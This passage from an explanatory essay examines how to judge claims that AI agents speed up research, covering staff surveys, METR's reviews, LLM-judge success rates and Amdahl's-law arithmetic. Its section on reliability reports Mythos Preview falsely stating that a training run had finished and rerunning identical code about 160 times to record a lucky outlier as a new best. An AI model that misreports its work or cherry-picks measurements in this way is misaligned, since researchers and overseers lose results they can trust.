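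METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a survey that may have had this second problem. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The least alarming answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. Five people initially chose a more alarming answer, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it thought the follow-ups and the survey's wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

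Reports about old models probably understate what current agents can do. METR's first trial and Anthropic's 2025 survey both concern models that have since been replaced several times. But the trial also found that people misjudged their own speed by 40 percentage points, and a better model doesn't necessarily correct that. Subtracting 40 points from every later estimate would still be a mistake, because the figure comes from 16 people doing one kind of work with early-2025 tools.

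### Reports of reliability

Estimates of reliability have a similar problem, because only noticed errors can be counted. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended Claude Code sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. This is a sensible way to follow a trend in programming, but an experiment with an unnoticed flaw could count as a success, as it could in Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions.

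The choice of cases can matter more than the judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unproductive direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But when Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, if a researcher makes a poor choice one time in ten, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Anthropic explains that the 64% isn't a fair comparison between Claude and people, but someone who saw only that figure could easily mistake it for one.

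The tasks researchers delegate may show their trust better than a percentage does. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Yet one employee told Anthropic, "If it's throwaway debug[ging] or research code, it goes straight to Claude." That makes sense if a mistake only means running the code again, but less so if the code produces a number that stays in a paper after the code is thrown away.

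Asking the agent to check its own work doesn't remove the uncertainty. The Mythos Preview card describes a user who requested a tutorial on optimising code for a different type of processor, asked twice for fact-checking, and still found errors. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had processed all of its intended data, because it mistook the target amount for the amount processed so far. A researcher who had asked only how the run was going would have recorded the experiment as finished.

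Even a measured speed can mislead if the agent chooses which measurements to keep. While optimising some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky result. In its notes, it put the stable median at about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. The difference is only 1.4%, but picking the best of many repeated runs could also make a useless steering vector appear to work.

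### What insiders know

Staff estimates can still be useful, because Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview before outsiders could and know which projects they would have attempted without it. A trial lasting several months may also describe models that people no longer use by the time its results are published. Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure, but still considers a careful survey of employees, managers and leaders one of the best ways to assess models that a company hasn't released.

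Outside reviewers often depend on insiders. Anthropic provided non-public material for METR's review of the risk report, including the survey questions. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR published several criticisms. Review on these terms is useful but not fully independent.

Some reports also go against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's account of its own model, Mythos Preview. In the first weeks that staff used the model, several people claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found the contribution was real, but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Interpretability researchers could easily overestimate a model's contribution in the same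 way, as with the feature in Evo 2 that turned out to be a rediscovery.

But the admission also partly serves Anthropic's interest, because it supports the company's case that the model hadn't dramatically accelerated AI development. A report is more convincing when neither motive explains it. The amateur who abandoned the soft-prompt project had no product to defend and gained little by describing 36 hours of mostly unusable work. METR's second trial is reassuring for a similar reason, since METR published results that went against its own well-known finding and explained why they probably understated the benefit of AI.

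Insiders know their own tasks best but are less able to judge how much a whole team gained, which is one reason METR recommends that companies survey managers and people who study productivity. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey. METR tentatively suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more realistic, but they may instead have overreacted to it or had work less suited to AI.

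### From faster code to a faster project

A researcher can be right about how much faster the coding went and still give a misleading impression of the project. Suppose a steering project would take 40 hours by hand, with 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of choosing prompts, interpreting results and writing. An agent makes the coding five times as fast, so it takes four hours. Reviewing the agent's work adds eight hours, a fifth of the original project. The new total is

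20 + 20/5 + 8 = 32 hours,

and the project is 40/32 = 1.25 times as fast.

If the researcher forgot to count the review time, the project would seem to take 24 hours and be 1.67 times as fast. Once review is included, better coding agents can help only a little more, because the project would still take 28 hours, or be 1.43 times as fast, even if the coding took no time. Review time matters more, since the whole benefit would disappear if review took 16 hours instead of eight.

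This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, for example, human review became a new bottleneck as agents produced more code. The 20 hours of other work might also fall if an agent suggests good controls or drafts the paper. If the agent works overnight, the project may finish days earlier even though the researcher saves only eight hours, so calendar time and working time need separate figures.

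### What a useful report would record

Most of the missing information is easy to record during the work. The example below uses the same 40-hour project, with invented results.

| What to record | Example | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task, and whether the researcher would have done it by hand | Test whether *v* makes faces smile; yes | How much of the gain is extra work |
| Model, scaffold and date | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, August 2026 | Whether newer agents have made the result outdated |
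| Forecast hours, written before starting | 40 by hand, 28 with an agent | How good the researcher's estimates are |
| Actual hours of the researcher's time | 32 | How much time the agent really saved |
| Review hours, as part of that total | 8 | How carefully somebody looked for errors |
| Errors found, and how | A random vector of length 55, found by reading the code; too many weddings, found by reading 20 prompts | Which checks worked |
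| Result of a re-run | With new prompts, 118 of 200 faces smiled instead of 150 | Whether the result held up |
| Outcome | Finished, with a smaller effect than first reported | Whether the average leaves out failures |

The number of errors found is hard to interpret unless the report also states how long reviewers spent looking. Finding no errors in eight hours of review is reassuring, but finding none in ten minutes is almost no evidence that the experiment is sound. The report should also describe how the experiment was re-run, including whether the re-run used new prompts.

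The 40-hour forecast is still a guess, but writing it down beforehand prevents the result from influencing it. A group with many similar tasks could do better by tossing a coin to decide which ones to do by hand. METR's second trial suggests how this could go wrong, so the group should list all its tasks before the first toss and keep the unfinished ones in the results.
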